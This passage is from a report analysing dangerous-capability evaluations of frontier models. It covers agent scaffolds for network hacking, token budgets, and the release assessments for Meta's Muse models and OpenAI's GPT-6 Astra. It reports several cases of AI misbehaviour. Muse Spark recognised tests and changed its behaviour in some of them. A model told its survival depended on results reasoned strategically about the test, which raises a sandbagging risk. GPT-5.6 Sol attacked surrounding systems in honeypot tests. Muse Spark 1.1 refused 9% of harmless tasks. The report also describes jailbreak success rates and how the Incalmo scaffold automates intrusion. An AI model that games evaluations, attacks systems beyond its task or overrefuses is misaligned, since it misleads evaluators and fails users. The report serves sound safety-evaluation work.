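Their results weaken the case for treating repeated attempts as enough. For Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on school exercises, ten plain attempts came close to matching ten attempts with improved prompts. But for the stronger models on harder tasks, increasing plain attempts from four to 16 added only 1.4 points. A tester who followed Wei and colleagues' minimum advice to repeat each task until the score levelled off would have stopped there and missed other tasks that the same models could solve when allowed to revise their own scaffold.

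## How much scaffolds and token budgets change results

An attacker who can download a scaffold written by experts doesn't have to improve one himself. Researchers measure how much difference a scaffold makes by keeping the model the same, changing the software around it and comparing the scores. The differences are very large in some of these experiments and almost zero in others.

### Turning plans into commands

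In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The agent had to steal important files or take full control of key machines, which meant breaking into one machine and using it to reach others. It had five tries of up to 75 minutes at each network. The agent reached at least one target in 3 of the 40 networks with a command-line scaffold, whose prompt the researchers had written with an expert, and in 37 with a scaffold called Incalmo.

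In the command-line scaffold, the model types every command itself. In Incalmo, it chooses from five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Conventional programs carry out the task. If the model chooses to move to a server, for example, a program looks up the server's known flaws, finds a matching exploit in a library, runs it and installs malware that gives the agent reliable control. Incalmo also keeps a database of everything the agent has discovered, which the model can query, and a service that works out possible routes to a target.

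One of the networks imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Using Incalmo, Sonnet 4 scanned the outer network and broke into a web server, which got it no further into the network. It then tried a second web server, found login details stored there in plain text, and used them to get into the databases. Copying the data from all 48 databases took 54 minutes. The most expensive run in the study cost about $15.

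Singer and colleagues also looked at why the command-line scaffold failed. Between 47% and 90% of the agent's actions were irrelevant to its goal, depending on the model and the network, and it often got the commands for relevant steps wrong. Its context filled with raw output, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from one command.

The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered, using ten networks and ten models. Without the five high-level tasks, no model succeeded in any network, even though the models could still use 19 simpler ready-made actions, including one that exploits a well-known flaw in web software. Without direct access to the database and the route service, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

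It's debatable whether the figure of 37 measures the model at all, since much of the hacking skill is in Incalmo's code. For this reason, Wei and colleagues barred their attacker from using outside help. In a release assessment, though, the tester wants to know what an attacker could do, and Singer and colleagues published Incalmo, so anyone can download it. A tester who used only the command-line scaffold would have badly underestimated what someone could do with Sonnet 4.

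The same experiment suggests that Sonnet 4 added little risk if an attacker already had Incalmo. All ten models, including small and older ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in at least six of the ten networks. The networks were easier than real ones in some ways, since they had no defenders and the agent needed to exploit only publicly known flaws. The same team designed both the networks and the scaffold.

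### Whether stronger models still need the help

In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) ask whether specialised hacking scaffolds are just a temporary remedy for weak models. Their scaffold has 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 in the core of Incalmo. A planner keeps a list of tasks and passes them one at a time to an executor, which starts with an empty context, runs the commands and returns a summary. The same model does both jobs. The machine it works from has standard hacking tools installed, but the model has to operate them itself.

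Cochise was tested on Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows servers divided into three domains (groups of machines and accounts that an organisation manages together). The agent starts inside the network, as if it had already got past the outer defences. It made five runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and five with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With each model, it took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three runs. Gemini cost $0.11 per compromised account, compared with $0.74 for Opus.

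By contrast, when Singer and colleagues replaced Incalmo's programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model had to carry out every task itself and failed in all three networks they tried. The difference could mean newer models can do the work that used to need expert programs, but the targets also differed. Game of Active Directory is a flat network with common Windows flaws, while the earlier networks had several separate parts that the agent had to cross.

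Happe and Cito didn't test their models in a larger scaffold, so they can't say how much one would have helped. In a pilot, they tried a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which they note has no way of managing a long task. The model made the initial break-in but got no further. They treat this result as an observation about one model at one time. They expect models to need less scaffolding as they improve, though smaller models may still need it.

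### More tokens

A good scaffold helps little if the tester stops the agent too early. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how much six models gained from token budgets far larger than testers usually allow. Their scaffold summarised old messages once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
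| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro: long software tasks | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests gained little because their usual limits were already high. That can't explain the HealthBench result, where a limit 600 times higher made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, some of the gain came from allowing the model more guesses.

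For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues used results that AISI had already collected on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and on The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens on the tasks and 100 million on the range. The conversation counts toward these limits again each time the scaffold resends it, so an agent averaging 100,000 tokens of context would use up 50 million in 500 calls to the model.

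All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on the range were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high average that was still short of all 32 steps. AISI has reported that this version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both AISI cyber ranges.

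"Still improving" is a weak claim here. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the rate of improvement at the limit as

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

and treat a curve as level if g is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model counts as still improving if it gained more than 0.3 points in the last doubling. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two extra successes out of 355 are enough. On the range, so is one extra step in one of the five attempts. The curves show that testers hadn't reached the models' limits, but a model just above the threshold might gain very little from another 50 million tokens.

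A small token budget can also distort comparisons between models. Newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, especially the hard ones, and solved them more reliably, but they often needed large budgets to reach these higher scores. A developer who gives a new model and its predecessor the same small budget may therefore conclude that the new one is hardly more dangerous. The study used only one simple scaffold, so a better one might have raised the scores further.

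### Large differences outside hacking

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases in which the same model scored differently in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL. On a smaller set of software problems, GPT-5 solved 46% of tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

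Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when models of similar ability do long tasks. The cases they collected are weak evidence for this because they come from leaderboards and company reports, where settings other than the scaffold may also differ. People are also more likely to report striking gaps in results.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another had the model write a plan, then carry it out. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

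The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. Starace calculated this figure by excluding runs interrupted by a software fault, which affected many of Anthropic's models in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduced the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, which the fault didn't affect, the gap on the same questions was 6 points.

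The simplest scaffold also had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than planning. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. An explicit planning stage might help less if the model could already reason at length before acting.

### Studies that find little difference

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. For each model, the scaffolds' success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other. The 8-point gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points.

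The scaffolds differed far more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two took a similar number of turns. The true ratio may be smaller, because the published figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models. That is surprisingly few for a scaffold that has to send the model its instructions and the conversation so far. Vats and Golev think the ratio is robust but say it may partly reflect differences in how the scaffolds count tokens.

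The results above don't show whether a gap of a few points comes from the scaffold or from chance. To check this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also ran the same model twice in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on problems from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold changed the result about 13% of the time, and so did rerunning the agent in the same scaffold.

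No scaffold was consistently the best. On a larger set of 447 easier problems, eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. But OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the maximum length. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest problems, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. Averaging over models would largely hide both effects.

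*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a much larger study of how scaffolds affect scores for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. It covered six models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

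These results are little evidence of how scaffolds affect hacking agents. The benchmarks measure how a model behaves, mostly through single multiple-choice questions, and a scaffold can make little difference when the task is to pick an answer. When the scaffold offered tools, the models used one in only about a quarter of the runs. The other runs were hardly different from asking the model directly.

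### What could explain the disagreement

The studies probably disagree largely because their weaker scaffolds differed in quality. Liu and Han compared finished products that all let a model run commands and see the results, while Singer and colleagues compared a command line with programs that already contained an expert's methods. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also create a large gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

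Another explanation is that strong models need less help. Before testing this directly, Starace predicted that the leading models would have smaller gaps than the weaker ones, but the results contradicted the prediction. Among Anthropic's models on the harder questions, the strongest had the largest gap once the interrupted runs were excluded. This isn't conclusive because the tools differed, but it's better evidence than the success of Cochise, which wasn't compared with another scaffold.

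The effect seems to depend on the particular pair of model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues describe this by dividing the variation in scores into three parts:

total variation = variation between models + variation between scaffolds + interaction

The interaction between model and scaffold is large when the best scaffold for one model is a poor choice for another, as with OpenCode. The average difference between scaffolds can then be close to zero, even though switching would help or harm each model considerably. This also happened in Gringras's study, where map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the questions about flattery by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

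Task length should also matter, because a longer task gives the scaffold more chances to lose information or recover from a mistake. The evidence is mixed. With interrupted runs excluded, the gap for Opus 4.7 was 3 points on GAIA's easier questions and 28 on the harder ones, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of about 20 points on both. Liu and Han found no consistent winner even on problems that would take a person more than an hour. None of these experiments varied length alone, so this explanation is largely untested.

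Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context window was only 20,000 tokens. But in Liu and Han's own tests, mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't manage context, scored on average within 2 points of Claude Code on the 447 easier problems. Most of those problems probably fitted in the models' context windows, while a long intrusion is much more likely to overflow them.

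The effect of answer format is well established, but it mainly explains the map-reduce result. That scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones and gives each to a separate copy of the model. It usually drops the multiple-choice options, so most copies answer an open question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores on the affected benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points, even without a scaffold. Some of that change came from scoring the open answers by a different method. Format matters less in a capture-the-flag task, where the agent either finds the hidden text or doesn't.

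Token use may explain why scaffolds seem equal in one study and unequal in another. A scaffold that uses many tokens will do badly under a tight limit but may do as well as the others under a generous one. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, and McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget in only one scaffold. Testing this explanation would require running several scaffolds at several budgets, which none of these studies did.

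### How far published tests lag behind

Many published tests use models and settings well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to compare each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

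The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one on the index, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was growing by about four points a year.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median paper was still 3.52 points behind. Authors who report dates may choose newer models, or the estimated dates may make the overall gap look too large.

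Papers often omitted settings too. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% of the full texts reported whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A reader might conclude that AI fails at a medical task when the study had tested one small model with no tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such shortfalls could compound. If each of nine choices, such as the model, the tools and the prompt, preserved 95% of the best possible performance, together they would preserve 0.95⁹, or 63%. This assumes that the losses are independent, which they admit is unrealistic. They also didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. Their audit covers academic papers, not developers' pre-release assessments. A developer at least tests its own newest model,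 but it can still leave out the settings that a reader needs to interpret the score.

### What an evaluator should disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist for academic papers. For tests of agents, the experiments above suggest that an evaluator should report at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and whether reasoning was on
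- the scaffold's version, prompts and tools, and any expertise built into it, such as a library of exploits
- how the scaffold manages context, including what it deletes or summarises and what it stores elsewhere
- the limits on tokens, rounds, time and money, and how many attempts ended because they reached one
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the agent learned when it had succeeded
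- the score at several token budgets, so readers can see whether it was still rising
- how much the score changed when the evaluator ran the same agent again
- the format of the answers, the scoring method, and how the evaluator counted runs that a software fault had interrupted

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context, how the loop runs, which actions are possible, what the scaffold stores, and how it checks results. Testers can use this list to check that a description of a scaffold is complete. If a report names the tools but omits the memory, another tester can't reproduce the agent.

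The number of tasks also determines how small a difference the test can detect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. A developer who finds no significant difference on 40 hacking tasks should therefore report how large a difference the test could have missed.

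Evaluators should also explain their choice of scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using the same scaffold for every model or testing each model in several. Using one scaffold is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can understate the ability of a model that works better in a different scaffold, as Meta's generic tool format may have done with CWM. If a test is meant to show how dangerous a model could be, evaluators should try several scaffolds and report the highest score along with the others.

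## Meta's Muse models in an app, a developer interface and as open weights

Between April and September 2026, Meta released models from its Muse family in its own app, then through an API and, for one smaller model, as open weights. Version 2 of Meta's framework was new when the first model came out. Outsiders gained more control over the models as access widened, so the tests should have changed too.

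| Release | Date in 2026 | Access | What an outsider controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Meta AI app | Messages |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June (safety report) | Meta AI app | Messages |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | App and API | Standing instructions, tools and scaffold |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open weights | Everything, including the weights |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | API | Standing instructions, tools and scaffold |

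### Muse Spark in the Meta AI app

Meta unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April, as Kahn reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which describes the safety tests, is dated 20 days later.

The testers evaluated the model alone, without the app's filters or standing instructions, and used a helpful-only version to estimate the most it could do. They also tested the complete app, with Meta's tools and safeguards. The headline capability scores come from the model alone, which still had its trained refusals.

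For agent tasks, Meta gave the model a command line, Python and a way to shorten old messages. Users of the app can't attach their own tools, so these tests went further than the release required. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users had no access to the weights, a reasonable assumption for a hosted app.

Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the virology test that Meta had earlier given to CWM, more than twice the score of either CWM or the human experts. Results from the two rounds of testing seem comparable, since Llama 4 Maverick scored about the same in both.

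Meta also tested the model on "bottlenecks", the practical steps that stop most would-be attackers. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on tasks about chemical threats, 50.0% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an attack. An open-weight model that Meta didn't name scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%. Under version 1.1 of the framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what that model already offered, as it had argued for CWM by pointing to gpt-oss-120b. Instead, Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out a substantial contribution to a chemical or biological threat scenario, and rated Muse Spark high before safeguards. The new baseline, which leaves out general-purpose AI, seems to have affected this rating.

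Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because of its safeguards. The app refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, above the framework's example figure of 80%, and 99.4% of requests about chemical weapons. Meta also monitors users for signs of persistent misuse, but it keeps the details private, so outsiders have to judge the lower rating mainly by the refusal rates.

The model refused less reliably when an automated attacker adapted its messages over several turns. In a test covering all kinds of forbidden content, the attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time against the model alone, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. The test didn't measure how often someone could get help with a weapon from the app, which has extra filters, but the result is a reason for caution about the 98% figure.

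The model solved 65.4% of Cybench hacking tasks on the first attempt and 79.0% within ten attempts. This passed the framework's 75% trigger in at least one category, so harder tests were required. On CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software, the model scored 43.5%, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which requires an agent to chain several steps across a network. Irregular, the company that built CyScenarioBench, reports in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model had solid basic knowledge of hacking. Meta rated the risk moderate or lower, mainly because the model was so far from being able to automate a serious attack.

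### Whether the model knew it was being tested

A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. Meta investigated and found evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision, and most were external evaluations with public materials.

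The model wrote that it suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. The rate was close to zero in the tests of dangerous capabilities, which is some reassurance that the model wasn't hiding its skills. But the method counts only suspicions that the model writes down, and Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible.

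Meta tried to provoke the behaviour in Muse Spark 1.1 by telling a helpful-only version that its survival depended on the results. Under the strongest pressure, the model reasoned strategically about the test in 30.1% of cases, but its average score on chemistry and biology questions fell by only 2.6 percentage points.

### Contemplating and the tests Meta didn't repeat

Contemplating is a slower mode built on Muse Spark, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel and the system combines their work. It uses much more computing power per answer. Users still reached the model through a text chat in Meta's own app, so Meta tested the mode only where longer reasoning might matter in such a chat, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

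For chemistry and biology, Meta ran only the tests suited to its own app "without external tools", leaving out those in which an agent operates biology software. The new mode did better than Muse Spark on five of the six tests Meta ran. The largest gain was on ProtocolQA, where the score for finding errors in laboratory protocols rose from 87.3% to 93.7%. Meta kept the high rating before safeguards and the lower rating after them.

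One weakness is that Meta normally tested the mode with the app's safeguards on and left refused questions out of the scores. If the app refused the most hazardous questions, the capability scores mainly cover the remaining questions, which were easier to answer. This probably didn't affect the decision, since Meta had already rated the model high.

For hacking, Meta didn't rerun its agent tests and assumed that Contemplating mode was as capable as Muse Spark. It argued that users couldn't connect the mode to their own tools, and that the April tests had already covered a more permissive release. This is a good argument for an app, because an agent needs to run commands to break into a network.

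Meta also claimed that, "for a given token budget", the mode would add little to an agent's hacking ability. This is less convincing, because the mode's purpose is to spend more tokens. In Meta's later figures, Muse Spark stopped improving on Cybench at about 300,000 output tokens per attempt, so longer attempts alone might not have helped. However, it solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks with ten independent attempts than with one, and agents working in parallel might achieve part of that gain. Meta could have tested this by running Contemplating on the same 40 tasks, though the result would have mattered more for an API than for the app.

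### Muse Spark 1.1 with other people's tools

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, as well as to app users. It advertises the API for agents that do long tasks and call tools. Selected partners already had a private API preview in April, according to a secondary source, systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. If so, some outsiders had API access about three months before Meta published its tests for the API. Meta's April report describes that month's release as having no API.

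Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) mainly assesses the API because it gives outsiders the most control. Meta reran most of the April tests, this time reporting capability scores from the helpful-only version.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' screening | 54.1 | 63.2 |
| BioDesign Tools: research tasks with biology software | 39.2 | 55.2 |
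| Cybench, one attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench, ten attempts | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios completed at least once in 20 attempts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

(In April Meta gave the older model 46.2 on BioDesign Tools, so the gain there may be smaller than the table suggests.)

The API can't explain the higher hacking scores, because Meta had also given the model a command line and Python in April. Some of the increase may come from using a version that didn't refuse. But most of the increase was on the medium and hard Cybench tasks, where refusals are unlikely to have been concentrated, so the new model is probably much more capable.

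Meta also added ExploitGym, a harder test in which the agent receives a known flaw in widely used software and has to write a working exploit. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 5 of 869 tasks within two hours. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216, though with different settings.

Meta concluded that it could no longer rule out a high risk rating for hacking before safeguards, so it adopted that rating as a precaution. The rating fits the two examples of high-risk evidence in Meta's framework. The first is one completed network attack at pass@10, if the agent triggers no alert. The model completed one network scenario once in 20 attempts, which is a pass@10 of 50% for that scenario. The second is a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software, and the model's few successes on ExploitGym are close to that.

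API access also makes an attack cheap to attempt. The hardest Cybench tasks took a median of roughly 240,000 to 360,000 output tokens per solution. At Meta's starting price of $4.25 per million output tokens, that output costs about $1 to $1.50, excluding the charge for input.

Developers can write their own standing instructions for the model, which gives attackers another place to put a jailbreak. To test this, Meta created instructions that worked against early versions of Muse Spark 1.1 and paired them with 80 harmful hacking requests. With all safeguards on, 2.8% of the requests succeeded, compared with 32% to 43% for three rival models on their own APIs. Meta then used its helpful-only model as an attacker that kept rewriting the instructions and the request. This attacker succeeded on 3.9% of 254 requests for more severe kinds of hacking.

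These results support the lower rating after safeguards, at least against this automated attacker. But Meta accepts that jailbreaks which adapt to a model's defences remain an unsolved problem, and a determined attacker needs only one working jailbreak. The safeguards also burden legitimate users, since the protected model refused 9.0% of harmless hacking tasks for agents, while none of the three rivals refused more than 2.5%.

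#### Where the API tests fell short

Meta tested tool use well but paid less attention to the scaffold. The agent had a command line, Python and a simple loop that alternated between reasoning and acting. A developer can connect the API to an expert scaffold such as Incalmo, so an attacker might achieve more than the one scenario out of ten that the agent completed. Version 2 of the framework includes a commitment to a scaffold optimised for the task.

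Meta's review of the CyberGym runs suggests that the agent could do better by using debuggers more often. It used debuggers and similar tools in well under 10% of runs, but succeeded in 73% of the runs where it used a debugger. Meta attributes this to inconsistent use of the available tools "rather than a capability limitation". An attacker might fix it with a better prompt. The gain could be smaller than the 73% figure implies, since the model may have chosen the debugger on tasks it was already close to solving. Meta could have checked this by prompting the agent to use a debugger and rerunning the tests.

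Meta divides chemical and biological risks into three outcomes. In the most ambitious, highly skilled people develop a new biological weapon. In April, Meta postponed a full assessment of that outcome until a later release called for one, noting that Muse Spark had no API. The July release added an API, and Meta reran the tests with biology software that it considers most relevant to skilled attackers. But in its chemistry and biology assessment, Meta rates only the other two outcomes as high and states no conclusion on new weapons. It also gives no new bottleneck scores. Meta had already rated the model high, so a conclusion on new weapons might not have changed the rating. It would still matter, because skilled attackers are the people most likely to get past the safeguards.

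### The move to Muse Spark 1.3

Access stayed much the same with Muse Spark 1.3, but the model changed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* describes a model trained for agentic workflows. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) dates the release to 2 September and mentions an evaluation report from Meta. The 75.4 in the title is the score Meta reported on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. Two days after the release, the benchmark's public leaderboard did not yet include it.

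The hacking and biology scores for version 1.1 can't be used as scores for this model. Training a model to work better as an agent could improve the skills that held version 1.1 back, such as using a debugger and completing long attacks. A fair retest would therefore repeat the network and exploit tests, even though developers had gained no new kind of access.

### Muse Glimmer with open weights

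On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from (trained to imitate) the larger Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says it is designed for agents that run on a person's own computer. The licence allows commercial use, and the smallest version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

Meta says in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that its framework doesn't cover Glimmer, because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. If version 2 of the framework did cover Glimmer, Meta would have had to train it in the dangerous domains before releasing the weights. Meta's safety team assessed Glimmer anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

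The card reports no training to increase dangerous skills and no malicious fine-tuning. For its methods, Meta refers readers to the April report on Muse Spark. That report excluded malicious fine-tuning because users wouldn't have Muse Spark's weights, but anyone can download Glimmer's.

Meta ran chemistry and biology tests on Glimmer. The table compares three results with other models' scores and with the expert scores Meta published for CWM.

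| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 37.0% | 49.7% | 26.1% | 48.0% | 22.0% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 55.7% | 44.9% | 59.6% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 54.4% | 41.2% | 58.9% | 33.0% |

Meta argued that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, were more capable. It had made the same kind of comparison for CWM, even though version 2 was supposed to rely on such comparisons less. Meta also reports that its bottleneck tests supported a moderate rating, but it doesn't give the scores. Those scores would be the most useful evidence here because Glimmer, like Muse Spark, beat the experts on all three tests in the table.

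Meta inferred the open-weights model's hacking rating from Muse Spark's. A weaker model should be less dangerous under the same conditions, and Muse Spark's rating rested mainly on its limited ability, which doesn't depend on safeguards. But an open release changes the conditions. Muse Spark's rating also relied on the model's refusals and on monitoring by Meta, which isn't possible when a model runs on someone else's computer. A rating carried over from an app also leaves out the fine-tuning that the framework's hacking test requires for an open release.

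Meta had the means to retrain a model as small as Glimmer and test the result. Glimmer, like gpt-oss, was built for agent tasks, so retraining might have added little, as happened when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to hack, but the result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about Glimmer.

#### A weaker model can still be a bigger open release

Meta's reading of its framework is plausible. By the rule of thumb applied to CWM, a model of Glimmer's size would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the framework's computing threshold, roughly 40 times as many as CWM was trained on. Glimmer also did not surpass Muse Spark on any of the six chemistry and biology tests for which Meta published scores.

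The problem is comparing an open model with a hosted one. Muse Spark scores higher than Glimmer, but an attacker can't download it or remove its safeguards. Glimmer looks much more impressive next to the models whose weights Meta had already published. It scored 11 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick in virology and solved 76.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.9% for CWM with Meta's own agent. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers could publish increasingly capable smaller models without ever triggering its retraining rule. Comparing each open release with the company's earlier open releases would close this gap.

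Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* says Meta had launched the model with closed weights only five days earlier. It also reports that Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases. Meta justified opening Glimmer by calling it a weaker relative of Muse Spark, but it can't say the same of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark 1.1 was already rated high-risk in biology before safeguards, and the filters and monitoring that lowered its rating work only while Meta runs the model.

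## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with different safeguards for different users

Meta widened access to its Muse models over five months, usually by releasing a new model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a single model with looser safeguards for some users than for others. One test can't cover such a release, because different users get the model with different filters.

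### Who gets which version of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches it in hacking if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated any model Critical.

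The rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI then judges how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment, taking safeguards into account. Meta similarly rated Muse Spark before and after safeguards. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, so OpenAI can't avoid that requirement by proposing a narrow release, as Stein-Perlman worried Meta could under its first framework.

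OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Permissions for security work differ by group:

- ordinary customers can use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review, but not to create exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports
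- accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version of the model's behaviour that refuses a broader range of requests
- a small group of testers gets the advanced hacking abilities first
- members of Daybreak Blue, a level of access for defensive work, get them later

*Path to Astra* doesn't explain how OpenAI checks applicants. In an earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI verified individuals automatically and took requests from companies, according to a secondhand summary, *Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, and said wider access to it required extra vetting, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

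### Which Astra each claim describes

The best-known results for Astra come from several different assets.

| Result | Version tested | Safeguards against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws | Astra with Daybreak Blue access | Looser than in the public product |
| Refused 91.5% of hacking requests in jailbreak tests (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) | Apparently the model alone | Trained refusals only |
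| Never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's "honeypot" tests (GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% of tests) | Astra in a simulation | Not active |
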